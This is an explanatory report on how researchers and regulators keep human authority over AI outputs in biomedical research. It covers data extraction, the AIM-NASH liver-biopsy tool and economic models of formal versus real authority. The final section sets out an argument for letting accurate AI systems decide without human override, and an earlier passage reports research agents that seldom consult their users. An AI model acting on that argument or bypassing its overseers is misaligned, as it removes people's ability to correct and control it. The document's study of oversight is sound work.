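# Human authority over AI outputs in clinical and biomedical research, and the training that sustains it

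## Reviewing an AI output and deciding on it

Clinical and biomedical researchers now use artificial intelligence (AI) at nearly every stage of a study. Some AI systems score medical images or pick out patients who might join a trial. Others are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can answer questions and write prose or code. An AI research agent uses an LLM to carry out several steps of a study, such as searching, coding and analysis, with little human input. An AI output is anything an AI system produces that enters a study, from a single score to a draft conclusion.

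Research organisations and regulators generally want a human in charge of AI outputs. In practice, that person may work out an answer and then use the AI system as a cross-check, or may glance at the system's answer and accept it. The finished paper may look the same either way. The difference shows when the system is wrong, or when it is unavailable and someone has to read the evidence without it.

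### One trial, read in two orders

A meta-analysis pools the results of several trials of a treatment into one estimate. Someone first has to take the size of the treatment effect and its uncertainty from each trial report, a step called data extraction. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) note in *Collecting data*, a handbook chapter for systematic reviewers, that researchers often have to calculate or convert the numbers they need from those reported.

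Suppose a researcher is pooling trials of a blood-pressure drug and uses an AI tool to extract data from one report (the trial and its numbers are invented). The tool gives a difference of −6.2 mmHg between drug and placebo, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in each group of 81 patients, and highlights the table row it used. She checks that row in the report. It shows that pressure fell by 11.4 mmHg on the drug and 5.2 mmHg on placebo, each figure followed by 1.2 in brackets, with 81 patients in each group. The numbers match, so she accepts the output.

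The tool's output contains two errors. First, it treats 1.2 as a standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ from one another. According to a footnote under the table, 1.2 is a standard error, which measures how precisely the trial estimated a group's average. The standard deviation is the standard error times the square root of the group size: 1.2 × √81 = 10.8. The tool's mistake gives a 95% confidence interval around −6.2 of −6.6 to −5.8, when the correct interval is −9.5 to −2.9. In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, a trial's weight is one divided by its squared standard error, so this trial would count for 81 times as much as it should. Second, the 81 patients per group are only those who finished treatment. The trial randomised 100 to each group, and a different table covers all of them.

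Suppose instead that she reads the trial before she opens the tool's answer. Her protocol, the plan she fixed before starting, calls for results from everyone randomised. She finds the table with all 200 patients, where pressure fell by 9.8 in one group and 5.7 in the other, with a standard error of 1.1 in each. She writes down the difference, −4.1, with an interval from −7.1 to −1.1, and only then looks at the tool's −6.2. Because the numbers differ, she goes back to the report. The mistake could have been hers, but in this case she can see where the tool's number came from and explain why hers is the right one for the study.

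The first time, she carried out a review: she checked an output that already existed, and could accept, amend or reject it. The second time she made a decision, which means choosing between options on grounds that the chooser can state and defend, with the power to make the choice hold. Decision authority is the right to make a decision together with the knowledge, time and means to make it differently from what the AI system proposes. (Economists call the bare right formal authority, and effective control over the outcome real authority.)

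Human oversight is a looser term than any of these. It covers any arrangement that lets a person monitor an AI system and correct, override or stop it. The researcher exercised it both times. In a position statement for four organisations that publish evidence syntheses, Flemyng et al. (2025) ask for human oversight of AI, hold authors accountable for the content and findings, and want authors to declare when they use AI to extract numerical data. The statement does not define "human oversight", so a researcher could plausibly claim it whichever order they worked in.

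The reviewer was checking whether the number matched the report, and it did. Nothing in that task prompted her to ask which number the meta-analysis should use, though a careful reviewer would have read the footnote.

The second order of work resembles an older practice at Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care. Cochrane asks for at least two people to extract outcome data independently, with a procedure for resolving disagreements set in advance. This is meant to catch mistakes and to stop one person's biases from shaping the selection of data. As a hypothetical example, if a tool gets 5% of values wrong and a reviewer misses half of those errors, 2.5% of the values go into the analysis wrong. If the tool and the researcher each get 5% wrong independently, both are wrong on only 0.25% of values, and an error goes unnoticed only where they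 make the same mistake. The assumption of independence is doubtful, since a badly placed footnote can mislead both. Reading every trial first also takes nearly as long as working without the tool.

### What a review can lack

The most important difference the second time was that the researcher formed her own view before she saw the tool's. Without one, she had nothing to compare −6.2 with. She could also see the alternatives. The highlighted row took her straight to the patients who finished treatment, and she could have checked it perfectly without learning that another table existed.

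A reviewer also needs grounds for the decision. "The protocol calls for everyone randomised" is a reason a colleague can dispute, and a much stronger one than "the number matched the one on the screen". Some tools now attach a written rationale to each output. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) argues, however, that an explanation generated by an opaque system is itself an output that someone has to evaluate, and that it may not faithfully represent the computation behind the answer.

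Time limits how much a reviewer can decide for herself. Forty trials with ten outcomes each yield 400 values. Checking them at one minute each takes under seven hours, while reading and deciding at twenty minutes each takes more than 130. If a research group budgets only for checking, the reviewer will not have time to decide on most of the values. She also needs the power to reject a result. Her right to do so has little effect if her supervisor has already circulated the pooled result, or if nobody can extract the data again by hand before the deadline.

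Review still has value. Greengrass takes from earlier work three properties that keep a wrong output from doing harm: a person can detect the error, a person can correct it without disproportionate effort, and the output cannot by itself trigger anything consequential. The standard deviation of 1.2 is reasonably easy to detect as an error. Someone who has extracted blood-pressure data by hand would probably question it, because patients vary by far more than that. But her review would depend on a skill she acquired by doing extractions herself.

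### Where AI outputs enter research, and what checking them costs

Hart, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in tissue engineering and regenerative medicine*, describe the use of AI in five stages of research in their field: extracting knowledge from the literature, designing experiments, running them, interpreting data and communicating results. They give the human a task at each stage, such as verifying sources at the first and judging biological plausibility at the second. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, covers a wider range of systems, from clinical calculators to agents that run laboratory robots, and argues that the more an agent can do, the more evidence and oversight it should need. Neither paper sorts tasks by how easily a person can check the result, but many of the risks they describe can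 be sorted this way.

| Research task | Typical AI output | Quick to check | Slow or hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | List of papers, summary | Whether a cited paper exists | Which relevant papers are missing |
| Data extraction | Effect size, group sizes | Whether the number appears in the report | Whether it is the right number for the question |
| Image scoring | Cell count, tissue grade | Gross failures in a sample of images | Slow drift, or bias tied to one microscope or scanner |
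| Trial recruitment | List of eligible patients | Whether each listed patient meets the criteria | Eligible patients whom the list omits |
| Analysis code | Script, results, plots | Whether the script runs and gives the same result again | Whether the method suits the question |
| Hypotheses and design | Ranked ideas or conditions | Conflict with well-known biology | Whether the idea is true |
| Drafting | Text, references | Grammar, existence of references | Whether the conclusions go beyond the data |

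A person can usually check what is in an AI output easily, but it is harder to spot omissions or a wrong choice of question or method. For example, an analysis script can run without errors and still leave out a variable that explains both who got the treatment and who fell ill.

In some fields, a machine can check AI outputs. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, point to mathematics, where proof software accepts or rejects each step, as the clearest case of AI-produced claims that anyone can verify. In other fields, the materials needed for a check are often missing. Among the 24 research systems they examined, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that a person would need to reproduce a run. Their sample comes mainly from computational research on AI itself, so the percentages may not hold for biomedicine. In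 biomedicine, the equivalent check is an experiment, which is strong but slow. Hart and colleagues therefore treat AI-generated designs as candidate hypotheses until someone has tested them.

Designers can also reduce how much the reviewer has to check. Ahn describes an evaluation, with older models, in which researchers gave LLM agents clinical calculators instead of having the models do the computation. Wrong answers fell from 88% to 16% for agents using one family of models and from 64% to 4.8% for the other. When a validated tool does the arithmetic, the reviewer can concentrate on whether the agent chose the right calculator and entered the right values. Ahn lists eligibility checks among the tasks that suit such constrained agents, which is relevant to trial recruitment. However, even a well-built tool cannot find a patient whose record lacks the relevant test.

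### Five roles for the human

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role left to the user. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, since developers can make even a very capable agent consult its user before every action. Their running example is a report on the economic impact of generative AI, but the roles fit the meta-analysis well.

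As an operator, the researcher plans and directs the work, and the agent helps when she asks, for instance by summarising a trial. As a collaborator, she edits a plan that the agent has drafted, splits the tasks with it and can take over its share at any time. As a consultant, she hands over planning and execution, and the agent asks her for expertise and preferences, such as which patients the analysis should include. She may have to request changes to its work rather than make them directly. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it cannot resolve a problem, needs a password or needs her approval for a consequential action. As an observer, she can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

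The names "consultant" and "collaborator" can mislead because Feng and colleagues use them for the human, while an older scale included in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses them for the AI system. Feng and colleagues' version has begun to spread. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts their five roles and places them in a series of automation scales that began with a ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea equipment.

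A user whose role changes from consultant to approver typically goes from deciding to reviewing. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent may ask a consultant what they want from the final report, while it asks an approver to confirm a format it has already picked. Feng and colleagues do not describe this change in terms of deciding and reviewing, but they ask how designers can keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping".

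The boundary between reviewing and deciding doesn't follow the autonomy scale exactly. The extraction tool in the first reading had very little autonomy. It did one task when the researcher called it, and she was by any standard its operator. She still only reviewed, because she saw its answer before forming her own. By contrast, an approver who wrote a detailed protocol has already decided which patients and which time point count, and the agent applies her rule. She keeps decision authority over the rule, provided she can tell whether the agent followed it. The order in which the person and the system reach an answer seems to matter at least as much as the level of autonomy.

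Current research agents mostly leave the human to set the goal and judge the result. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list 19 representative systems, and in seven of them human feedback comes mainly after the agent has finished. They also tested whether an agent would consult a user. Given a tool for asking questions and encouragement to use it, an agent running on GPT-5-mini asked once across ten research tasks. When the instructions forced it to ask before every action, it asked 92 times and scored 0.24, down from 0.39 without the tool. Its questions were answered by an automatic prompt to continue, so the lower score doesn't show what effect a scientist's answers would have had. The single question is the more telling result, even though it comes from one small model, because a scientist whom the agent doesn't consult can in effect only observe its work.

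### What happens to the person's skill

Relying on AI outputs can cause two kinds of harm. The immediate kind comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag. The researcher would show this bias if she noticed that 1.2 was oddly small and accepted it anyway, or if she assumed that a trial had no serious side effects because the tool extracted none.

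The other harm builds up over time and shows in unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task without AI. Deskilling is losing a skill through relying on AI. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because AI did the work during training. *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary on how dentists learn, links never-skilling to the formative years and deskilling to experienced practitioners. Mis-skilling is learning an error or a bad habit from AI outputs, as when a student who has approved hundreds of data extractions comes to believe that the number in brackets is always a standard deviation. AI-off practice, which is scheduled work or testing without AI, is meant to maintain and measure unaided performance.

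These terms come largely from medicine, and so does much of the measured evidence, partly for practical reasons. A radiologist reads thousands of similar images, a biopsy or an expert panel can often settle which readings were right, and a hospital can compare work with and without the AI system. Few research tasks offer that combination. But in both settings, a trained person interprets incomplete evidence, receives a suggestion from a system whose workings she cannot inspect, and answers for the result. Some tasks are nearly identical. For example, a pathologist grades tissue for a trial in much the same way as for a patient. Emami and colleagues explicitly raise the worry about lost skill among scientists, especially junior ones.

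The analogy between clinicians and researchers is weaker on time and feedback. A clinician in the middle of a procedure may have seconds to question a suggestion, while a researcher can reread the paper, rerun the code or ask a co-author, so clinical studies may overstate how often researchers would follow bad advice. They may also understate it, because researchers can lack feedback on their mistakes. Hart and colleagues describe a field where the correct label for tissue quality or functional success is often provisional, and a researcher who accepts a wrong label there may never find out. Studies of people sorting scans into fixed categories also don't test how researchers choose their questions and methods. Even within medicine, it is uncertain how well findings transfer between tasks. Greengrass limits his framework to diagnostic reasoning and excludes manual skills and purely perceptual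 tasks because they involve different mechanisms. Findings about reading scans should therefore apply fairly well to image scoring in a trial, less well to data extraction, and hardly at all to choosing a hypothesis.

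## What rules and regulators require of the human in charge

AIM-NASH is an AI tool that scores liver biopsies in drug trials for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly called NASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. In February 2025 a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualified the tool, which means the agency can accept evidence from it as scientifically valid when a company applies to market a drug. The agency's reasoning and its questions to the developer, PathAI, are public. They show how the agency came to accept one pathologist using the tool in place of three pathologists working without AI.

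### Why a single point matters

A pathologist grades a MASH biopsy on four scales. One slide shows the amount of fat (steatosis, 0 to 3), the inflammation inside the liver's lobules (0 to 3) and the swelling of injured liver cells (ballooning, 0 to 2). These three grades add up to the activity score. A second slide, stained to show scar tissue, gives the fibrosis stage, from 0 for no scarring to 4 for cirrhosis.

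Trials use the scores to select patients and to measure outcomes. A patient typically needs an activity score of at least 4 to enter, with at least 1 on each of its scales, and a fibrosis stage within a set range, often 2 or 3. A patient may count as a responder if fibrosis drops by one stage and the activity score does not worsen. Another common endpoint is resolution of MASH, which requires a ballooning score of 0 and an inflammation score of 0 or 1. A one-point difference on a single scale can therefore determine whether a patient is admitted or whether the treatment counts as successful.

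Pathologists often differ by that much. In the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), pairs of pathologists who read the same slides without AI gave the same score 70% of the time for steatosis, 62% for fibrosis, 56% for ballooning and 45% for inflammation. PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* cites an earlier study in which experts marked about a hundred possibly ballooned cells on one slide but agreed unanimously on only one of them.

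Sponsors, the companies that run the trials, have dealt with this by paying for more readers. Usually two central pathologists, who read the slides from every trial site, score each biopsy, and a third settles their disagreements. In a newer variant, three pathologists score separately and the trial uses the median score.

### The validation studies

AIM-NASH produces its scores in two steps. One set of neural networks labels each pixel of the scanned slide as fat, inflammation, scar and so on. PathAI trained these networks on 116,346 annotations from 76 pathologists. A second set, trained on scores from ten liver pathologists, turns the labelled image into scores. Training included estimating each pathologist's tendency to score high or low, so that the tool could leave those tendencies out of its scores. PathAI then locked the tool, so it doesn't change as it processes new slides.

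To test it, PathAI compared its scores with those of a reference panel, made up of two expert pathologists and a third who broke ties. The measure was weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A two-point disagreement counts twice as much as a one-point disagreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. PathAI set out to show that the tool was at most 0.1 worse than individual pathologists.

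In the first study, the tool worked alone on 607 biopsy samples from three trials. It met the target on all four scales and did clearly better than individual pathologists on ballooning (0.597 against 0.430). It gave identical scores each time it processed the same image. When three laboratories scanned the same slides separately, its scores matched 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the scale.

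The second study added human review and covered 1,501 cases, again from three trials. Six liver pathologists reviewed the tool's scores, while at least three of a group of eight read each case without the tool. The table gives the kappas against the reference panel. The last column comes from an extra analysis that used the newer three-reader method both to combine the unaided pathologists' scores and to recalculate the reference.

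| Scale | One pathologist, no AI | AIM-NASH alone | One pathologist with AIM-NASH | Combined pathologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 | 0.743 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.443 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 | 0.522 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 | 0.719 |

A pathologist using AIM-NASH did much better than one without it on inflammation and ballooning, and about the same on steatosis and fibrosis. The agency had also asked for a comparison with combined pathologists, because a pathologist with the tool would replace the panel, not a lone reader. The combined pathologists did better than the pathologist with the tool by 0.067 on steatosis and 0.064 on fibrosis, and neither confidence interval includes zero. Both intervals stay within the margin of 0.1, so the tool passed.

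The European Medicines Agency's *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)* emphasises instead that the new method varies less than a consensus of three pathologists. Both findings can be true, because a very consistent method can still differ from the experts. The reference was a panel of pathologists, so the kappas show how well each method reproduces expert opinion, not how well it measures the disease.

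The choice of scorer can change a trial's result. PathAI submitted data from several completed trials that researchers had rescored with AIM-NASH alone. In a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the tool's scores showed a statistically significant effect on the main endpoint, while the central pathologist's did not. In a trial of semaglutide in patients with cirrhosis, the pathologist found that inflammation had decreased in 38% of the placebo group, while the tool found a decrease in 13%. Across the trials, the agency saw changes in both directions and no sign of a systematic bias towards success.

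### Does the central pathologist decide?

The agency's agreed context of use, which states what the tool may do and how, describes AIM-NASH as an aid to "a single central pathologist". The pathologist first confirms that the sample is good enough to score and looks for signs of other disease, then takes "an active role" in interpreting the output by accepting or rejecting each of the four scores.

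In the workflow that the European Medicines Agency found acceptable, the pathologist rejects the tool's score only if hers differs from it by two points. If the scores are within one point of each other, she records her agreement and signs out the case. After a rejection, the slide goes to a second pathologist. If the two pathologists cannot agree, the first pathologist's score is final.

Suppose a patient enters a trial at fibrosis stage 3. A year later, AIM-NASH scores the new biopsy as stage 2, but the pathologist thinks it is still stage 3. Because the difference is one point, the tool's score stands. If the patient's activity score hasn't worsened, the trial counts the patient as a responder, while the pathologist would have counted a failure. She examined the slide and had the right to reject a score, but she could not change the fibrosis stage that determined the patient's result.

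In the second validation study, pathologists differed from AIM-NASH by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the scale. They differed by two points in 0.27% of cases for steatosis and 1.83% for fibrosis, or about 4 and 26 cases. The tool also has a known weakness around fibrosis stages 2 and 3, where many trials recruit and one point can decide whether a patient qualifies. Compared with unaided pathologists, AIM-NASH readings identified about 9 percentage points more of the patients whom the reference panel placed at those stages, but were worse, by nearly as much, at excluding patients whom the panel placed outside them. A pathologist who sees stage 1 where the tool gives stage 2 has to let the score stand.

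The restriction exists because the old variability would return if every pathologist could move every score by a point. On the 79 slides that several pathologists reviewed with the tool, kappas between pairs of them ranged from 0.906 to 1, compared with slightly below zero to 0.735 without it. Much of that gain probably comes from the workflow, though, because two pathologists who disagree with the tool by one point in opposite directions both sign off on the same score.

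In this report's terms, the central pathologist mostly reviews the scores. The workflow does not require her to record her own score before she sees the tool's, and she can overrule the tool only when its score is far from her view. She does make decisions about the sample, on grounds she can defend, and those decisions stand. She can declare a biopsy too small or too badly stained to use, ask for a new stain or scan, or find a different liver disease. PathAI did not train AIM-NASH to do any of this.

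### What the agency asked about supervision

The agency noticed that AIM-NASH seemed to perform about as well without a pathologist as with one. In the table, adding a pathologist raises kappa by 0.001 to 0.003 on three scales and by 0.017 on fibrosis. Even the fibrosis gain may be partly due to pathologists excluding slides they considered unusable. The agency granted that a pathologist's involvement had "face value", but told PathAI that "the usefulness of the manual supervision should also be justified on data".

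PathAI agreed in its answer that the algorithm alone did as well as or better than a pathologist alone. It mainly argued that a future trial might involve a drug that works in a new way, different entry criteria or a different staining method, and that a pathologist would serve as quality control if the tool then went wrong. The pathologist would also judge the samples and confirm the diagnosis. PathAI wanted to keep the limits on changing scores because scoring needed to be consistent and the algorithm had performed well by itself.

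The argument is reasonable, because a safeguard against rare failures would barely move an average over 1,400 slides, most of which the tool handled normally. But the same average is not evidence that the safeguard works. To test that, PathAI would have had to show pathologists scores with known errors, as experimenters have done with other kinds of readers.

Yet elsewhere in the file, both PathAI and the European Medicines Agency rely on the pathologist as a safeguard. PathAI had listed conditions that were missing from the tool's training, such as unfamiliar artefacts, stains and scanners. The agency considered these gaps relatively unimportant because a qualified pathologist always takes part. When the agency asked whether small software changes might add up to a large one, PathAI again pointed to the pathologist. It is not obvious how she would notice, because a slow drift of one point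 on borderline slides would look like the ordinary disagreement that she is told to accept in the workflow.

The agency did add checks that do not depend on the individual reader and are more likely than she is to reveal drift. It advised drug companies to plan analyses of whether a drug's effect changes when they use the tool's scores for rejected slides instead of the human ones. PathAI agreed to track how often scores differ by one point and by two, and to compare new cases with consensus scores. In their marketing applications, companies must also report any change to the tool.

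The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar position. On 8 December 2025 the FDA (2025) announced that it had qualified AIM-NASH as its first AI drug development tool. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA cleared 1st AI tool for liver disease trials*, pathologists remain responsible for interpreting the results and review the entire slide and the tool's output before they accept or reject the scores. The tool is now called AIM-MASH AI Assist (MLO, *PathAI's AIM-MASH AI Assist achieves FDA qualification for MASH clinical trials*, 2025). PathAI (2026) states that it is for use in MASH trials and not in diagnostic procedures. A pathologist may therefore use its score to judge whether a drug worked in a trial patient, but not to diagnose that patient in a clinic.

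### Who must do what under the general rules

Most AI outputs in research never go through a procedure like this one, and more general rules apply. In clinical trials, the main one is ICH E6(R3), the January 2025 version of the international guideline on good clinical practice. Under this guideline, the investigator, who leads the trial at a site, may delegate tasks but keeps ultimate responsibility and must supervise the people who do them. Supervision should be closer where patients' safety or important data are at stake. Sponsors have a similar duty for work they hand to outside companies, which often includes the central reading of biopsies.

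In a MASH trial, this produces a chain in which the investigator enrols a patient based on a pathologist's score. The pathologist works for the sponsor's contractor and has accepted the score from a tool. Everyone in the chain can name the person responsible for the previous step, but the investigator cannot realistically rescore the biopsy. The guideline's delegation rules cover people and organisations, while the software falls under a separate requirement that computerised systems be fit for their purpose.

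Under the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug regulation, the company that submits the evidence is responsible for defining the question and the model's context of use, assessing the risk, and then planning, carrying out and documenting tests that match that risk. Risk depends on the model's influence, meaning how much its output counts relative to other evidence, and on the consequence of a wrong decision. The idea of influence is also useful for assessing a human reviewer's role. The model has less influence if the reviewer forms her own view and can act on it, but if she nearly always ends up with the model's answer, its influence is high whatever the protocol calls her. On the EMA's figures, AIM-NASH would have a high influence on the biopsy scores.

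In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA jointly published ten non-binding principles for good AI practice in drug development. One is that AI should be human-centric by design. Another, more relevant to the pathologist, is that developers should assess the performance of the complete system, including the interaction between people and AI. PathAI's second study did this for ordinary slides.

The European Union's AI Act describes oversight in the most detail. Article 14 of the text adopted in 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,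 authority and support. That comes close to decision authority as this report defines it, although the Act does not expressly mention time.

Much research falls outside these duties. The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't qualify for that exemption merely because a scientist uses it, but Article 14 still wouldn't normally apply, because summarising papers and writing analysis code aren't normally high-risk uses. Article 4, on AI literacy, applied more widely before the EU amended the Act in 2026. Its 2024 wording required providers and users of AI systems at any level of risk to make sure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. A laboratory could meet that duty with a course on how language models work, which wouldn't teach anyone to catch the tool's errors in the blood-pressure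 example.

### Authors and committees

Once the study is finished, rules on authorship apply. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not allow AI systems to be authors because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work. Human authors must disclose their use of AI, review its output carefully and take responsibility for everything they submit. They must also have contributed substantially to the work, helped to draft or critically revise the paper, and approved the final version.

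These rules establish whom an editor contacts when a number turns out to be wrong. They are weaker on how the author came to vouch for that number, particularly when an AI research agent has made dozens of choices about data and methods that its user never saw. A journal can hold the user to the responsibility they accepted, but accepting it doesn't give them knowledge of those choices.

The problem is harder for committees that approve research in advance. A journal can correct or retract a paper, but an ethics, biosafety or animal-research committee gives permission for things that nobody can undo. Suppose a scientist asks to use 60 mice, a number that an AI system calculated from an assumed effect size. The committee learns almost nothing from a promise in the application that "a human will review all AI outputs." That person might check that the formula is correct and never ask where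 the effect size came from. If it is too optimistic, the mice will die in an experiment too small to answer its question.

The AIM-NASH file suggests better questions for such a committee. It could ask who will review each output, what that person is qualified to judge without AI, and whether they will record a view before seeing the system's. It could also ask how large a disagreement must be before the human's answer prevails, and what happened when people tested the arrangement on outputs known to be wrong. An applicant who has thought about oversight should be able to answer most of these in a paragraph, and the committee has reason to look more closely at one who can't.

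An inspector can tell from a trial's records who is answerable for an AI-generated score but, even when oversight is well arranged, not whether that person exercised any judgement in accepting it. Suppose two pathologists each accept a fibrosis score of 2. One studied the slide for several minutes and would have given a 2 herself, while the other glanced at the number and clicked. For both, the files will show a name, a qualification and an acceptance.

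## Theory: when the right to decide gives real control

The two pathologists who accept a fibrosis score of 2 have the same right to reject it, but only the one who studied the slide is in a position to use that right. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model this gap in companies by separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Top executives, for instance, can reject the projects that their divisions propose, but they often rubber-stamp them because they know less than the divisions do and might pick something worse.

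### A superior who knows the answer some of the time

In the model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects that look alike at first. Each can make an effort to find out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E and then picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. The subordinate succeeds with probability e. If he succeeds and she doesn't, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his favourite suits her. Because some projects would do harm, a superior who has learned nothing does better to accept his proposal than to pick blindly. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

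EB + (1 − E)eαB

The researcher with the blood-pressure trials corresponds to the superior, and her extraction tool to the subordinate. The mismatch between them comes from the tool's training rather than from career interests. Its developers trained it to find numbers that fit a label, and those are usually, though not always, the numbers her study needs. This mismatch corresponds to α.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best choice of data from a trial is worth 100 to a researcher. The tool offers a proposal 90% of the time, worth 80 on average, and she has time to read the trial properly in 30% of cases. Her own reading contributes 0.3 × 100 = 30, and the tool's proposals in the remaining cases contribute 0.7 × 0.9 × 80 = 50.4, for a total of 80.4. In 63% of all cases, she accepts a proposal that she cannot judge.

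If she gave up the right to overrule the tool, she would expect 75. The right is therefore worth 5.4 to her, and all of that value comes from the 27% of cases in which both she and the tool have an answer. If she takes on more trials and can read only 5% of them, her formal authority stays the same, but the right is worth only 0.9 and she accepts proposals she cannot judge in 85.5% of cases.

The model also predicts how much a sensible superior will read. Each extra percentage point of E gains her (1 − αe)B ÷ 100, which is 0.28 here. If a better tool has a proposal 99% of the time, and its proposals are worth 95 on average, the gain drops to about 0.06. A reviewer who spends her time where it gains her most will therefore read less as the tool improves, even if she is neither lazy nor credulous.

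Aghion and Tirole describe some ways a superior gains or loses control that apply fairly directly to research. External members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it, because they have no time left to investigate. A superior who can stop a project only after it has started, when stopping does some harm, will step in only if letting it continue would do more. A researcher whose supervisor has already circulated the pooled result is in that position. But a superior who knows nothing about the options can still withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful ones. The researcher could refuse any standard deviation that arrives without the footnotes to its table, which takes her far less time than reading the trial.

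### When the alternative to a person is a machine

In the same model, the subordinate makes less effort the more often his superior overrules him. Overruling software does not reduce its effort, but the people who work with it may lose motivation. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, warns that giving AI systems too much authority can unintentionally have this effect.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model an organisation that can give the final say to a person or an AI system. The AI system's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, but the person must make an effort to learn what the options are worth. An organisation that wants this effort is more likely to give the person the final say. It may also invest less in making the AI system reliable, and may even adopt a biased one.

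Aghion and Tirole's arithmetic helps explain this odd result. Suppose a research assistant values having her own conclusion prevail at 10. If the tool's answer replaces hers in 90% of cases, working out a conclusion gains her only 1 on average. She has more reason to read the trials if the tool is worse or if she makes the final decision. The result depends on the organisation needing her effort. If the tool would do as well without anyone reading the trials, the same reasoning gives no grounds for leaving the decision to her.

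Even a motivated person can run out of attention. Gans (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the phrase "real machine authority" for cases where one person must oversee so many situations that their judgement gets worse. Beyond some point the machine has effective control, although nobody chose to give it control.

### When review lowers the error rate

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who forms a view is always right about what suits her. Real reviewers make mistakes and sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A calculation shows when review still helps.

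Suppose an AI system is right with probability p. A reviewer corrects a wrong output with probability c and spoils a right one with probability f. The outputs that are wrong at the end are the errors she missed plus the errors she introduced:

final error rate = (1 − p)(1 − c) + pf

Without her, the error rate is 1 − p. Review therefore lowers that rate if (1 − p)c is greater than pf, that is, if p is below c ÷ (c + f).

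For example, a reviewer might correct half of the wrong outputs and spoil 2% of the right ones. If the system is right 90% of the time, 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors. She corrects 50 of them and spoils 18 right answers, which leaves 68 errors, so the error rate falls from 10% to 6.8%. If the system is right 98% of the time, there are 20 errors. She corrects 10 and spoils about 20 right answers, so the error rate rises from 2% to about 3%. She breaks even when the system is right about 96% of the time (0.5 ÷ 0.52).

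The table gives final error rates for this reviewer and for two others, one who catches fewer errors and one who changes fewer right answers to wrong ones.

| AI system is right | No review | Corrects 50%, spoils 2% | Corrects 20%, spoils 2% | Corrects 50%, spoils 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 11.6% | 17.6% | 10.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 6.8% | 9.8% | 5.2% |
| 98% | 2% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
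| 99.5% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% |

These figures are illustrative calculations, not measurements. They assume that every output is either right or wrong, that all errors are equally serious, that a correction always produces the right answer, and that c and f stay the same however good the system is.

When a system is very accurate, the mistakes a reviewer introduces matter more than the errors she misses, because most of the answers she could change are already right. The two-point rule for AIM-NASH therefore makes sense. It lowers f by barring the pathologist from making small changes, although it also sets c to zero for one-point errors.

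The break-even point applies to the set of outputs the reviewer checks, which need not be all of them. Suppose that 15 of the 20 errors in the 98% case are among 100 difficult reports, such as badly scanned ones. If she reviews only those, she corrects 7.5 errors and spoils 1.7 right answers on average. The overall error rate then falls to 1.4%, but this works only if someone can identify the difficult reports beforehand.

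The answer can also change if some errors do more harm than others. At 98% accuracy, she corrects 10 errors and introduces 19.6, so her review reduces total harm if the errors she corrects are on average at least twice as harmful as the ones she introduces. That could easily be true if she catches tenfold errors in drug doses and her own mistakes are in the last decimal place.

The least realistic assumption is probably that c stays fixed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about people who run automated industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then expect that operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. By then the operator is out of practice. A better system fails less often, so its operator may need more training to deal with a failure.

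A reviewer of AI outputs may similarly stop expecting errors when accuracy rises from 90%, where one output in ten is wrong, to 98%, where one in fifty is. If c falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as a result, review leaves 3.6% of outputs wrong instead of 3%. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, Leonel, Du and Eyal (2026) raise this issue for laboratories, asking how scientists can stay meaningfully engaged with opaque systems rather than merely present.

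### The case for letting the better system decide

The formula also supports an argument against human authority. Once a system is accurate enough, letting a person overrule it makes the results worse, whatever that person's intentions or professional standing. In medicine, worse results harm patients. Slow human work also delays treatments, so people may die waiting for a cure that an AI system could have found years earlier.

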